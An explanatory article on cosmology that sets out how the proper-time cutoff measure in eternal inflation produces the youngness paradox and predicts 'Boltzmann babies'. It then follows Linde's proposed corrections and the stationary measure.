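# Boltzmann babies: why the proper-time cutoff predicts observers born of early fluctuations

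## Counting observers in an endlessly inflating universe

A Boltzmann baby is an observer formed by a rare fluctuation in the hot, dense early universe, without stars, planets or evolution. In *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), Raphael Bousso, Ben Freivogel and I-Sheng Yang showed that if the universe inflates forever and we compute probabilities with the proper-time cutoff, the simplest rule available, then typical observers are Boltzmann babies. Humans are not Boltzmann babies, so the three physicists concluded that the rule is wrong.

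### How inflation becomes eternal

Inflation is a burst of extremely fast expansion that, on the standard account, came before the hot big bang. It requires a state of matter whose energy density is high and cannot fall quickly. Alan Guth, in *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* (2000), calls any such state a false vacuum. Unlike ordinary matter, a false vacuum does not thin out as space expands, so each new cubic centimetre holds as much energy as the old ones. This means it has negative pressure, which in general relativity is large enough to make gravity repulsive, and space then grows exponentially. At the energies where physicists expect the forces of particle physics to merge, every length grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in roughly 10⁻³⁸ seconds.

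False vacuum is also unstable. When a region of it decays, the stored energy turns into a hot soup of particles, which then evolves as in the standard big bang theory. The result is a pocket universe, and ours would be one of them. As with radium, the probability that a given region has not yet decayed falls exponentially with time but never reaches zero. But Guth points out that in any inflationary model that works, false vacuum expands much faster than it decays, so its total volume keeps increasing.

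He illustrates this with a strip of false vacuum that triples in length at each step. One third of the strip then decays into a pocket universe, leaving two pieces that are each as long as the original strip. The next step leaves four such pieces, the one after that leaves eight, and the process continues forever.

In some models, the field that drives inflation has no stable resting place and rolls down a slope. Inflation can still be eternal in these models, as Guth explains in *Eternal inflation and its implications* (2007). In the time it takes lengths to grow by a factor of e, a region's volume grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the region splits into about 20 independent ones. Quantum jumps push the field up in some of them and down in others. If the chance of a net climb is better than 1 in 20, the number of regions at least as high on the slope as the first one increases, and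 inflation continues. Paul Steinhardt and Alexander Vilenkin found eternal inflation in models with a stable resting place in 1983, and Andrei Linde found it in models without one in 1986. Inflation is eternal only into the future, since under mild assumptions the inflating region must have had a beginning.

Oliver Janssen stresses in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) that no experiment has verified this hypothesis, though many of its ingredients are well tested.

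### Infinity divided by infinity

In an endlessly inflating universe, Guth writes, "anything that can happen will happen", and it will happen infinitely often. There are infinitely many pocket universes, and each one that forms by quantum tunnelling, as a bubble in the surrounding false vacuum, is infinite on the inside, so it contains either no observers or infinitely many. String theory may allow 10⁵⁰⁰ kinds of vacuum, but Bousso and colleagues note that a single kind of false vacuum is enough to produce these infinities.

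Suppose one wants the probability of observing the cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the big bang, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. One would naturally count the observations of each temperature and take the fraction at 2.7. In an endlessly inflating universe, both the number of observations at 2.7 and the total are infinite, so the fraction is undefined. A measure is a rule that turns these infinite numbers into finite relative probabilities. Most measures use a cutoff, which is a boundary in spacetime. One counts the observations up to the boundary, then moves it outward without limit. Finding the right measure is known as the measure problem, and Janssen still describes it as unsolved.

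The procedure also assumes typicality, which means that we can reason as if we had been picked at random from all observers of a stated class. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki dispute this assumption, but without it or a similar one, we cannot infer what we should expect to see from a count of observers.

Sensible cutoffs can give different answers however far out the boundary is, because the fraction of an infinite set that has some property can depend on the order of counting. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are odd. Guth rearranges them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, always two odd numbers and then an even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the fraction of odd ones now tends to two thirds. Pocket universes have no usual order, because none forms inside the region that light from another can reach, and relativity then allows different observers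 to disagree about which of the two came first.

Guth built a toy model to show how this affects the age a typical inhabitant would measure for their universe. At step n, 2ⁿ universes form. Each lasts for a time T, which spans many steps, and its inhabitants are spread evenly over that time.

One way to answer is to count only what has happened by some time T. If T is step 20, 2,097,151 universes have formed, about half of them at the last step. Only 2,047 formed before the last ten steps, so the last ten account for 99.9% of the total. Choosing a later T barely changes these proportions, so the typical inhabitant still lives within a step or so of the beginning of its universe.

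The other way is to take all the universes that form up to step 20 and count everyone who will ever live in them, including those who live after step 20. Most of these universes also form late, but this no longer affects the average because each is counted over its whole lifetime. The average inhabitant lives at T/2, halfway through their universe's lifetime.

Both procedures eventually include every inhabitant, and Guth admitted that he did not know how to choose between them. One or both may be mistaken, or the question may have no answer. Or the cutoff may be part of the physical theory, in which case the two procedures belong to different theories, each consistent.

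### Brains and babies

Counting observers over complete lifetimes is simple in the toy model because its universes vanish after a time T. A universe like ours may go on expanding long after its last star has burned out and its last black hole has evaporated. Accelerating expansion gives even empty space a tiny temperature. Janssen describes how this temperature produces fluctuations, one of which will, given enough time, assemble a working brain with false memories of a long life in a populated world. This is called a Boltzmann brain. The chance of one appearing in any given place and century is extremely small, but the cold era has no end and its volume keeps growing, so Boltzmann brains eventually outnumber all observers with ordinary histories. If we count observers over the whole lifetime of a pocket universe, we should therefore expect to be Boltzmann brains ourselves.

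Like a Boltzmann brain, a Boltzmann baby arises from a random fluctuation, but it forms soon after the local big bang rather than late in cosmic history. Matter is still hot and dense then, and the baby observes that heat. Babies are also extremely rare in any one pocket universe, and unlike brains they do not have an endless era in which to accumulate. They can dominate the count only if the counting rule gives early observers enough extra weight to more than offset this rarity.

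### The proper-time cutoff

Proper time is the time a clock measures as it travels along a given path. The proper-time cutoff uses it to date events throughout the multiverse. Bousso and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Choose a small patch of three-dimensional space. Almost any patch will do, provided that at least one of the paths leaving it stays in inflating space for ever.
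2. From every point of the patch, send out a freely falling clock at right angles to the patch (in spacetime), set to zero at the start.
3. Join up all the events at which the clocks read t. They form a surface, and the region between it and the starting patch is finite.
4. Count the observations of each kind in that region. An observation takes time, so count it only if it is complete before the clocks reach t.
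5. Take the ratio of the counts, and let t grow without limit.

If N₁(t) and N₂(t) are the counts for two mutually exclusive observations, their relative probability is

p₁/p₂ = lim N₁(t)/N₂(t) as t → ∞.

The two observations might be of life in two kinds of vacuum, or of two background radiation temperatures in the same kind of vacuum. In the toy model, this means stopping the clock.

Both counts go to infinity, so it is not obvious that their ratio settles down. It does, because one kind of space sets the pace for everything else. Let H_big be the expansion rate of the fastest-inflating kind. Lengths in it grow as exp(H_big t) and volumes as the cube of that, exp(3H_big t). Linde, in *Towards a gauge invariant volume-weighted probability measure for eternal inflation* (2007), works through a simple case in which fast space decays into two slower kinds, A and B, at rates Γ_A and Γ_B. Start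 with a volume V₀ of fast space and ignore the much slower expansion of A itself. The volume of A then grows only through fresh decays, at the rate Γ_A V₀ exp(3H_big t), and adding these up from time zero gives

V_A(t) = (Γ_A V₀ / 3H_big) × [exp(3H_big t) − 1].

The formula for B is the same with Γ_B in place of Γ_A, so the ratio V_A/V_B equals Γ_A/Γ_B. The slower kinds of space end up growing at the fast rate because the fast kind keeps producing more of them.

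Counts of observers grow at the same rate. The delay between a decay and the first observers multiplies a count by a constant, which is the source of the bias towards youth, but doesn't change the growth rate. Bousso and colleagues add that, because all counts grow as exp(3H_big t), their ratio is the same whether one uses the total up to time t, the rate of new observations at t, or the number made in a fixed interval just before t.

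The starting conditions don't affect the result either. V₀ has already cancelled, and if the patch initially contains no fast space, its volume grows more slowly only until some region jumps to the fast kind. That region and its descendants then come to dominate the volume. Guth shows how little a head start matters with an example in which one type of inflation starts with 10^1,000,000 times the volume of another, but the second expands 0.001% faster. After one second at typical inflationary rates, the second type has about 10 to the power 4.3 × 10³¹ times the volume of the first.

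### Where the rule came from, and what it leaves open

The idea of weighting probabilities by volume goes back to Linde's work in 1986. Linde and Arthur Mezhlumian made it more rigorous for models with a rolling field in *Stationary Universe* (1993). They wrote the distribution of volume over field values as a sum of terms, each growing at its own rate. The fastest-growing term comes to dominate, typically within about 10⁻⁴⁰ seconds, and after that the share of volume in each state stays constant. To get this result, they had to assume that inflation stops near the Planck density, where known physics breaks down. They gave the full analysis in a longer paper with Dmitri Linde, *From the Big Bang Theory to the Theory of a Stationary Universe* (1993), and Linde and Juan García-Bellido developed the approach further up to 1995.

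Looking back, Linde called this the simplest of the proposed measures. He credited it with applying one rule to every situation, being well suited to explaining why the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, is so small, and having no problem with Boltzmann brains. A Boltzmann brain can appear only once its pocket universe is old and cold, and by then new pocket universes vastly outnumber those as old as its own.

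The choice of clock is a weakness, though. General relativity does not require the use of proper time, and Linde and colleagues acknowledged in 1993 that their distributions change if one measures time by the amount of expansion instead.

Even with the clock fixed, the rule is not fully defined. Gravity pulls neighbouring paths together wherever matter clumps, and once two paths cross, the same event has two clock readings. Bousso and colleagues avoid this by considering only expanding regions and ignoring clumps, which, as they concede, strictly speaking leaves out all known observers. The rule is also undefined where a bubble forms. Bubbles form by quantum tunnelling, and the small region where this happens has no definite classical geometry for a path to follow, so nobody knows how to continue the clocks that pass through it. Bousso and colleagues could only study paths outside that region.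 They found that a path contributes less to the count the closer it comes to the region, and they took this as some evidence that one can neglect the paths inside.

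## How the cutoff favours young universes and then chance observers

The proper-time cutoff counts only observations completed by time t, so it includes someone who lives long after their local big bang only if their pocket universe formed long before t. Few pocket universes formed that early, because the number forming rises steeply with time. Almost everyone the cutoff counts therefore lives in a younger universe than ours, which cosmologists call the youngness paradox.

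### The bias towards youth

Bousso and colleagues derive the bias for bubbles with the same physics as ours, which they assume form directly in the fastest-inflating space. They start with a simplification, the "square bubble", in which every bubble begins as an identical finite patch whose walls stay put. The age τ of an event is then t minus the time at which its bubble formed.

The number of such bubbles formed by time t is

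n(t) = C exp(3H_big t),

where C depends on the starting patch and on how often fast space decays into our kind. Let f(τ) be the rate at which observers make observations at age τ, in a region that expands along with its universe. This rate is the same in every bubble. An observation at age τ makes it into the count only if its bubble formed before t − τ, and there are n(t − τ) bubbles that did. So the number of observations at age τ is

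dN/dτ ∝ f(τ) n(t − τ) = C f(τ) exp(3H_big t) exp(−3H_big τ).

C and exp(3H_big t) are the same for every age, so they cancel when we compare ages. That leaves

dp/dτ ∝ f(τ) exp(−3H_big τ).

The first factor depends on astrophysics and biology. In our universe it probably has a broad peak at around 10 billion years, since there were no stars or galaxies early on and usable energy will eventually run out. The second factor comes from the growth of the multiverse and changes far faster. If string theory is right about the range of possible vacua, Bousso and colleagues expect H_big to be near the Planck scale, so lengths in the fastest-expanding space would grow by a factor of e in about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

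They compare observers who live 13.7 billion years after their big bang, as we do, with observers who live at 13 billion years. The gap of 700 million years is about 4 × 10⁵⁹ of those growth times. Multiplying by three, for the three dimensions of space, gives an exponent of about 10⁶⁰, so there are roughly exp(10⁶⁰) observers at 13 billion years for each one at 13.7 billion. The ratio of the two values of f is close to 1, and even a ratio of a trillion would make no difference. Even observers one minute younger than us vastly outnumber us.

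De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, reach the same conclusion by considering observers who evolved a billion years faster than we did. Those observers would outnumber us unless the chance of evolving so fast were smaller by a factor of more than exp(10⁶⁰). They point out that lowering H_big barely helps, because it is in the exponent. To reduce the mismatch between 13 and 13.7 billion years to a factor of e, H_big would have to be only about seven times our universe's present expansion rate, and inflation that slow would have far too little energy to produce a hot big bang.

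*Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse* (Salem, 2011) finds that young bubbles outnumber older ones by so much that the extra volume each older bubble should hold from growing longer is negligible, provided that space expands much more slowly inside the bubble than outside.

### Civilisations, particles and the centre of the world

Guth used the same growth to reach a stranger conclusion, that almost certainly no civilisation in the visible universe is even one second ahead of ours. Suppose a civilisation needs at least a time t_min after its big bang to become as advanced as ours. We exist, so our pocket universe is at least t_min old. If another civilisation in the visible universe were one second ahead of us, our pocket universe would have to be at least t_min plus one second old. Guth takes the growth time of the false vacuum to be around 10⁻³⁷ seconds, so the number of pocket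 universes grows by a factor of exp(10³⁷) every second. Universes old enough for us therefore outnumber those old enough for the more advanced civilisation by the same factor.

Guth lets the reader choose any definition of "advanced". He believes that replacing the sharp minimum with a spread of probabilities would complicate the argument without changing its result. He says this result might explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing, but he finds it more plausible that the rule for assigning probabilities is wrong.

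The bias also affects laboratory measurements. Linde, Vanchurin and Winitzki (2008), in *Stationary Measure in the Multiverse*, consider an experiment that times the decay of an unstable particle. If the particle decays earlier by δt, the observation finishes earlier by δt, so it can be completed before the cutoff in bubbles that formed δt later, which are exp(3H_big δt) times as numerous. The observed chance that the particle survives for a time s therefore falls as exp(−(Γ + 3H_big)s) instead of the usual exp(−Γs). A free neutron lasts about fifteen minutes on average, but with a Planck-scale H_big the typical observer would see it last about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and would measure practically the same lifetime for any other unstable particle.

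This prediction should be easy to test, and it fails. Linde and colleagues leave open whether a measure is flawed if it would alter results such as decay rates, which we can calculate without any measure over the multiverse once we know which kind of universe we are in. But the cutoff counts laboratory readings and readings of the sky in the same way, so exempting the laboratory readings would require an extra rule.

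In the 1990s Andrei Linde, Dmitri Linde and Mezhlumian found that the rule places typical observers near the centre of a region of unusually low density, which they called an infloid. The rule gives extra weight to regions where inflation ends slightly early, and these have had more time to thin out. Bousso and colleagues mention this result, which is harder to test, but turn to the temperature of the sky, where the conflict with observation is clearer.

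### The shape of a real bubble

The square bubble is wrong in obvious ways, so it needs checking before we rely on the formula. The wall of a real bubble accelerates outwards to almost the speed of light, and the space inside, at any given age, is infinite and negatively curved. Surfaces of equal age inside the bubble therefore do not line up with the surfaces on which the clocks all read t.

Bousso and colleagues worked out the true relation by following the clocks through the wall. A clock further from the centre meets the wall later. After crossing, it takes only about 1/H_big to settle into moving with the matter inside. Let t_nuc be the time at which the bubble formed, and let ξ be the distance from the bubble's centre, in units of the curvature radius of the space inside. Then an event of age τ happens when the clocks read

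t = t_nuc + τ + (ξ + e^(−ξ) − 1 + …)/H_big,

where the dots stand for small terms that depend only on ξ. The delay in the last term depends on where the event is but not on its age. When Bousso and colleagues put this into the count of observations, it splits into two factors:

dN/(dτ dξ) ∝ [f(τ) exp(−3H_big τ)] × [sinh²ξ exp(−3(ξ + e^(−ξ) − 1 + …))].

The first bracket is the formula from the square bubble, unchanged. So the youngness paradox is not an artefact of the simplification.

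The second bracket gives the positions of observers. Far from the centre, the volume available at distance ξ grows roughly as exp(2ξ), but the delay reduces the count as exp(−3ξ). The product falls with distance, so most observers live within a few curvature radii of the centre. Each bubble is infinite inside but contributes as if its volume were about 15.75 times the cube of the curvature radius, which is why a finite patch could represent the whole bubble.

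### From age to temperature

We infer τ from things we can observe rather than measuring it directly, and a critic could say that a measure should be judged only on its predictions for those observable things. Max Tegmark addressed this objection in 2005 by using the temperature of the background radiation, which falls as a universe ages. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) explains the idea as a survey of the whole multiverse at the present moment, in which the inhabitants of every region are asked how warm their sky is. Nearly all of them live in young regions and report a hot sky.

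Tegmark put the probability of a sky as cool as ours at about 1 in 10 to the power 10⁵⁶. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* gives this figure for temperatures of 2.75 K or less, and *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) gives it for temperatures below 3 K, a difference that hardly matters for a probability this small.

Bousso and colleagues follow Tegmark in using temperature, and they allow for the fact that it varies from place to place. At a given age, most regions are within about one part in 100,000 of the average. They take the probability of a temperature T at age τ to be roughly

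g(T|τ) ∝ exp[−10¹⁰ ((T − T_av)/T_av)²],

where T_av is the average at that age and falls as τ^(−2/3). To get the overall distribution of temperatures, one multiplies g by the probability of each age and adds up over all ages.

These formulas break down at early times, so Bousso and colleagues begin by ignoring everyone who lives before 10 billion years. Because exp(−3H_big τ) falls so steeply, practically the whole sum then comes from the first instant after that limit. The average temperature at 10 billion years is 2.7 K × (13.7/10)^(2/3), or about 3.3 K, and the prediction is

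dp/dT ∝ exp[−10¹⁰ ((T − 3.3 K)/3.3 K)²].

We measure 2.7 K. The probability of this temperature relative to the peak is exp(−10¹⁰ × (0.6/3.3)²), or about exp(−3 × 10⁸). The exact exponent is unreliable because the formula for g holds for temperatures near the average, and 2.7 K differs from the average by about 18,000 times the typical variation. But no plausible correction would make 2.7 K a likely reading, and an earlier starting age makes the predicted sky even hotter.

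*Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013) calls the cutoff "emphatically ruled out by observation", and *Cosmological selection of a small weak scale from large vacuum energy* (2024) rejects it because it predicts too high a temperature.

If the rule were right, nearly everyone who sees 2.7 K would be an early observer in a region that is cold by chance. Waiting another 3.7 billion years for the whole universe to cool reduces the number of observers by a factor of about exp(6 × 10⁶⁰) if H_big is at the Planck scale. 2.7 K can also be seen at 10 billion years in a region that happens to be that cold, which reduces the number by a factor of only about exp(3 × 10⁸).

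### Why chance beats waiting

The starting age of 10 billion years was only a convenience. Without it, the question is how early an observer can exist at all.

Observers with an ordinary history cannot appear very early, because stars have to form, planets have to cool and life has to evolve first. If they were the only observers, f(τ) would be zero before some minimum age, much like Guth's t_min, and the typical observer would live just after that age. But f(τ) is not zero at early times, because hot matter very occasionally produces a Boltzmann baby.

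Linde and colleagues estimate that the chance of such a fluctuation, with mass M at temperature T, is roughly exp(−M/T), where M and T are in the same units of energy. For 100 kg at 300 K, about room temperature, they get exp(−10⁴⁰). The background radiation was that warm very early in our universe's history. Loeb (2013), in *The Habitable Epoch of the Early Universe*, gives a range of 273 to 373 K when the universe was 10 to 17 million years old. In today's nearly empty vacuum, whose temperature is almost zero, the chance of the same fluctuation drops to exp(−10⁷⁰).

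Neither Bousso and colleagues nor Linde and colleagues work out how much earlier a fluctuation must happen for the growth of the multiverse to make up for its rarity, but a single division gives the answer. The exponent 3H_big τ changes by about 6 × 10⁴³ per second with a Planck-scale H_big, compared with 10³⁷ per second at Guth's slower rate.

| Fluctuation of 100 kg | Chance | Head start needed, Planck-scale H_big | Head start needed, Guth's rate |
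|---|---|---|---|
| In matter at 300 K | exp(−10⁴⁰) | about 0.0002 seconds | about 17 minutes |
| In today's vacuum | exp(−10⁷⁰) | about 6 × 10¹⁸ years | about 3 × 10²⁵ years |

A baby at 300 K has a head start on us of more than 13 billion years, but a fraction of a second, or at most some minutes, would be enough to offset the rarity of the fluctuation. With a Planck-scale H_big, this head start multiplies the number of babies relative to observers like us by about exp(2 × 10⁶¹). Accounting for the fluctuation's rarity subtracts 10⁴⁰ from that exponent, which changes its twenty-second digit. The estimate of 10⁴⁰ could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without affecting the result.

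A fluctuation in today's vacuum would need a head start hundreds of millions of times the age of our universe, even in the more favourable case. But Boltzmann brains have no head start on ordinary observers, so the cutoff favours Boltzmann babies, which form early, over Boltzmann brains, which form late. Linde had counted the absence of Boltzmann brains among the measure's merits, but he and his colleagues concede that it may result from the same bias that causes the youngness problem.

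Boltzmann babies outnumber ordinary observers even among observers who make a particular observation. According to Bousso and colleagues, for any background temperature, including 2.7 K, most of the observers who measure it arose from early fluctuations, because a fluctuation can produce that reading too.

They say only that the most likely observations are of the hot, dense early universe, and do not calculate when the typical baby forms. An exact answer would depend on what counts as an observer. Linde and colleagues chose 300 K because at much higher temperatures a human-like brain would be dead as soon as it formed, though they allow that short-lived brains could form earlier. Smaller observers would also be less improbable. An observation must be complete to count, so finishing quickly matters as well as starting early. With a Planck-scale H_big, spending one extra second on an observation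 reduces the count by a factor of exp(6 × 10⁴³), which far outweighs the improbability of the 100 kg fluctuation itself.

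## Attempts to correct the proper-time cutoff

Linde proposed a correction in May 2007, seven months before the Boltzmann baby paper appeared. He traced the youth bias to unequal starting times. Every kind of region in the multiverse eventually multiplies at the same rate, but those that appear later never catch up.

Suppose that two kinds of pocket universe both double in number at every step. One kind starts with a single universe at step 1 and the other with a single universe at step 11. From step 11 on, the early kind is always 1,024 times as numerous, so moving the cutoff outward without limit doesn't change this ratio. But if we count each kind ten steps after its own start, the numbers are equal.

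### Restarting the clock

Linde's model has a false vacuum that decays onto one of two slopes. On each slope a slower stage of inflation follows while the field rolls down, and this stage lasts longer on one slope than on the other. Let Γ be the rate of decay onto a slope, t the time the field spends rolling, and N the number of times that lengths grow by a factor of e on the way. The plain cutoff then gives

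V_long/V_short = (Γ_long e^(3N_long)) / (Γ_short e^(3N_short)) × exp[−3H_big (t_long − t_short)].

The fraction compares how often each slope is entered and how much space grows there. The last factor is the youth bias, and it changes enormously with the choice of clock. Linde wrote that using one clock for every kind of region is like "comparing apples to the trunks of the trees". He removes this factor by giving each kind its own clock, set to zero when that kind begins to grow steadily.

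If Δt is the delay before an outcome begins to grow steadily, restarting the clock multiplies its probability by exp(3H_big Δt). For any two outcomes,

P₁/P₂ = (p₁/p₂) × exp[3H_big (Δt₁ − Δt₂)],

where p is the probability from the plain cutoff and P the corrected one. In the two-slope model this leaves only the decay rates and the growth of space, so long inflation is now favoured. The answer no longer depends on the clock either, except for clocks that measure almost exactly the amount of expansion, where Linde considers his method unreliable.

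Linde also maintained that one version of the rule, which he developed with García-Bellido and Dmitri Linde in the 1990s, never had the paradox. *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem* (Linde 2006) describes the procedure, which is to find all the places where inflation ends, or where the temperature has some chosen value, and compare how much volume of each type flows through that surface. Everything on the surface has the same temperature, so the comparison cannot favor hot regions over cold ones. Linde complained that later critics, including Guth and Tegmark, had overlooked this.

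### Five repairs that Bousso and colleagues tried

Bousso and colleagues began with this older version, under the heading "Don't ask, don't tell". A rule that compares regions only at a chosen temperature cannot predict what temperature a typical observer will measure. It also cannot count observers, so it rules out the explanation of the small cosmological constant, which relies on there being few observers where the constant is large. The bias also still operates before regions reach the surface. Regions that finish inflating sooner flow through the surface sooner, so the rule favours the shortest inflation and predicts a strongly curved universe, whereas ours is very nearly flat.

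The other four repairs restart the clock but define Δt differently. For temperature, the obvious choice is the time that the universe takes, on average, to cool to T:

Δt(T) = 13.7 billion years × (2.7 K / T)^(3/2).

The correction would cancel the youth bias exactly if the background radiation had the same temperature everywhere at a given age. The probability of each temperature would then be proportional to the number of observers who see it. But some regions are colder than average by chance. The correction boosts the probability of a region that is already at 2.7 K after 10 billion years as though the region were 13.7 billion years old, and this boost far outweighs the region's rarity. The boost is even larger for colder regions, so the corrected rule predicts the coldest possible sky.

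Bousso and colleagues next let Δt be the time the multiverse needs to produce the first observation of a given kind. The actual moment depends on accidents, such as when a particular bubble happens to form, so they used the time at which the expected number of observations reaches 1. If the multiverse is already growing steadily at the start, the expected number for an outcome with probability p is

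N(t) = V p [exp(3H_big t) − 1],

where V depends on the size of the starting patch. Setting N to 1 gives exp(3H_big Δt) = 1 + 1/(Vp), and multiplying this by p gives the corrected weight

P = p + 1/V.

If V = 1 and an experiment has two possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their corrected weights are 1.9 and 1.1, which add up to 3. If we instead treat "one or the other" as a single outcome, its probability is 1 and its corrected weight is 2. The same observations therefore have a total weight of 3 or 2 depending on how we describe them, because the first result of any sort comes sooner than the first result of a particular sort and so gets a smaller correction. Bousso and colleagues call this "clearly absurd". The odds are also wrong, since weights of 1.9 and 1.1 turn a 90% chance into 63%. A larger starting patch reduces the error but also the correction, so the youth bias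 returns. With a very small patch, all outcomes become equally likely, however one defines them.

Linde had spoken of the time when steady growth sets in, and Bousso and colleagues tried to make that precise. They looked for the earliest time at which the count of an outcome grows at the rate 3H_big to within some tolerance, then took the tolerance to zero. This doesn't change the prediction for temperature. Suppose again that nobody observes anything before 10 billion years. At any cutoff, nearly all readings of 3.3 K come from regions that have only just reached that age. Nearly all readings of 2.7 K also come from regions that have only just reached it, but that are colder by chance. Both counts settle into steady growth at the same time, so they get the same Δt, which cancels when they are compared.

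Averaging and waiting for steady growth both fail because a temperature reading does not determine the age at which someone took it. Bousso and colleagues finally tied Δt to the age itself. They traced each observation back along its freely falling path to the bubble wall and counted it if the path crossed the wall before the cutoff, however much later the observation took place. This reproduces the delays in Linde's two-slope model and removes all bias toward early observations.

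It also removes the protection against Boltzmann brains, because it removes the youth bias completely. A single bubble eventually produces infinitely many of these brains, and the cutoff no longer makes the number finite once every brain counts from the moment its path entered the bubble. Don Page's *Return of the Boltzmann Brains* (2006) had compared this protection, Linde's earlier escape from the problem, to a population of lucid young people and senile old ones. If the population grows fast enough, the lucid outnumber the senile at every moment.

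The bubble wall is also a poor place to start measuring time. Δt must be accurate to about 1/H_big, but the wall has a thickness, and there is no sharp distinction between a wall and any other variation in a field.

Bousso and colleagues did not claim to have proved that no definition could work. They had discussed some of these definitions with Linde but did not present any as his view.

### The stationary measure

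Linde and colleagues replied in 2008 that the test with average temperatures had grouped regions by temperature too early. It then restarted one clock for the whole group, although the regions had reached that temperature in different ways and taken different amounts of time. The stationary measure restarts the clock for each distinguishable history, calculates the probability of each, and only then adds the probabilities of histories that lead to the same temperature.

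To explain what they mean by a history, Linde and colleagues follow one point through the slow stage of inflation and treat the field's quantum jumps as coin tosses. In each interval 1/H, where H is the expansion rate at that stage, the field jumps by H/2π. They write 1 for a jump down the slope and 0 for a jump up, which gives a string such as 1001011100100. A jump down leaves the surrounding region slightly less dense than average, and a jump up leaves it slightly denser. Expansion then stretches this imprint, so each digit describes the density on a different scale and no other jump can erase it. Regions with different strings therefore end with different distributions of matter. A real calculation would use shorter intervals and jumps of varying size, and would follow each history beyond inflation to the state of interest.

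This correction solves the problem of the cold region. It cancels 10 billion years of youth bias for a region that is at 2.7 K by chance at that age, and 13.7 billion years for one that cooled normally. Regions that are this cold early by chance are still rare, so most observers who see 2.7 K live in regions about as old as ours.

Between two temperatures in the same kind of pocket universe, the rule gives

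P(T₁)/P(T₂) ≈ [f(T₁)/f(T₂)] × (T₂/T₁)³,

where f(T) is the number of observers per unit of volume at temperature T. The last factor is just the growth of space as the universe cools. It favours 2.7 K over 3.3 K by a factor of about 1.8.

The correction also restores the usual predictions for laboratory experiments. If one outcome takes longer than another, its correction exactly offsets the extra time, and the ratio of their probabilities is again p₁/p₂. The predicted average lifetime of a free neutron is again about fifteen minutes, at least among laboratories in the same kind of pocket universe.

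Linde and colleagues find no Boltzmann-brain problem either. They use the name "Boltzmann brain" for hot early fluctuations as well as cold late ones, and they estimate the ratio of both to ordinary observers as

N_brains/N_ordinary ≈ Γ_brain × (T_ordinary/T_brain)³.

Here Γ_brain is the chance of the fluctuation, and each temperature is the one at which the corresponding count begins to grow steadily. For a 100 kg fluctuation at 300 K and ordinary observers at 3 K, the ratio is 10⁻⁶ exp(−10⁴⁰). Boltzmann babies are negligible because they are still rare but no longer gain weight from forming early. Late brains do not pile up, because once their total number is growing at the rate of the whole multiverse, waiting longer inside an old bubble adds no weight.

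Linde and colleagues also consider a much broader definition, under which a brain could be any computer that runs a suitable program, in any kind of vacuum. The chance of such a brain forming by fluctuation might then be as high as exp(−10²⁰). Ordinary observers would still outnumber these brains if the fastest-inflating space has a higher probability than that of decaying into at least one habitable vacuum, which Linde and colleagues think is likely.

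### How finely to divide histories

The stationary measure avoids the contradiction between 3 and 2 because it assigns probabilities to individual histories and adds them to get the weight of any group. But the result depends on what counts as one history. Suppose a tenth of the regions in some class reach their final state one second before the other nine tenths. If the whole class shares a clock, it starts when the early tenth reach that state, and the youth bias suppresses the rest by a factor of about exp(6 × 10⁴³). If the late regions have their own clock, they count in full, and the class has ten times as much weight.

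The probabilities converge only if the delays in all regions that share a clock agree to within about 1/H_big, or 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds at the Planck scale. An error of ten times that changes a ratio of probabilities by a factor of exp(30), about ten trillion. Linde warned in 2007 that a small error in the starting time could produce a very large error in the probabilities, and that the starting time might be much harder to identify in models with many kinds of vacuum. The binary strings are too coarse to specify the delays this precisely. If slow inflation takes 10⁻³⁸ seconds to stretch lengths by a factor of e, each digit covers about 200,000 intervals of 1/H_big. Linde and colleagues allow for shorter intervals, but they do not show that a quantum history has a duration defined that precisely.

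A defender could stop using clocks and adopt the correction's result as the rule, weighting each history by its probability and by the growth of space along it. An uncertainty of one digit in where the slow stage begins would then change a weight by a factor of only e³, or about 20. This rule is more robust and keeps what Linde wanted from the correction. But it is a new way of weighting histories and would need its own justification in models where regions pass through many kinds of vacuum.

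Dividing histories more finely also brings back the Boltzmann brains. The stationary measure suppresses late brains because they share a clock with earlier ones, so the youth bias still works against them. In an appendix, Linde and colleagues calculate the number of brains that form in the cold era after some age δt, with the clock restarted at δt. Leaving out less important factors, the ratio to ordinary observers is

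exp(−10⁷⁰) × exp(3H δt),

where H is now the slow expansion rate of our own vacuum, reduced slightly to allow for its decay. The second factor overtakes the first when δt is roughly 10⁸⁰ years. If our vacuum can last that long, and brains older than that count as a separate kind with their own clock, they outnumber ordinary observers.

So the measure must distinguish a 13-billion-year-old sky from a 13.7-billion-year-old one without sorting very late Boltzmann brains by age. Linde and colleagues suggest what may be a principled way to do this, which is to treat outcomes as distinct only if direct measurements in a given vacuum can tell them apart. Observers can distinguish a sky at 3.3 K from one at 2.7 K, but those in an almost empty universe have hardly any evidence of its age. In 2008 this was still a plan for further work, and Linde and colleagues thought that something with a "simpler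 operational meaning" might eventually replace the idea of steady growth.

### Later criticism and later uses

Freivogel, one of the three who had described Boltzmann babies, was still unconvinced three years after the reply. In *Making predictions in the multiverse* (2011), he wrote that he had not been able to find in the work of Linde and his collaborators "a relatively simple, well-defined modification" that agrees with observation. He objected to the stationary measure's definition, which is its weakest point, but did not claim that the measure makes a false prediction.

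The best later argument for the measure comes from a case that needs no cutoff. Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, compared two versions of the two-slope model. In the first, the field tunnels out of a false vacuum and inflation is eternal. In the second, there is no barrier, so the field rolls down one side or the other, and every region eventually collapses. The number of galaxies in the second version is therefore finite and can be counted directly. The side with longer inflation has exp[3(N_long − N_short)] times as many galaxies as the side with shorter inflation.

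Of the four measures that Linde and Noorbala tested, only the stationary measure gives the same factor whether or not inflation is eternal. When inflation is eternal, the plain proper-time cutoff switches to favouring the short side by a huge factor. Linde and Noorbala acknowledge that this inconsistency does not necessarily count against the other three measures, which were designed for eternal inflation.

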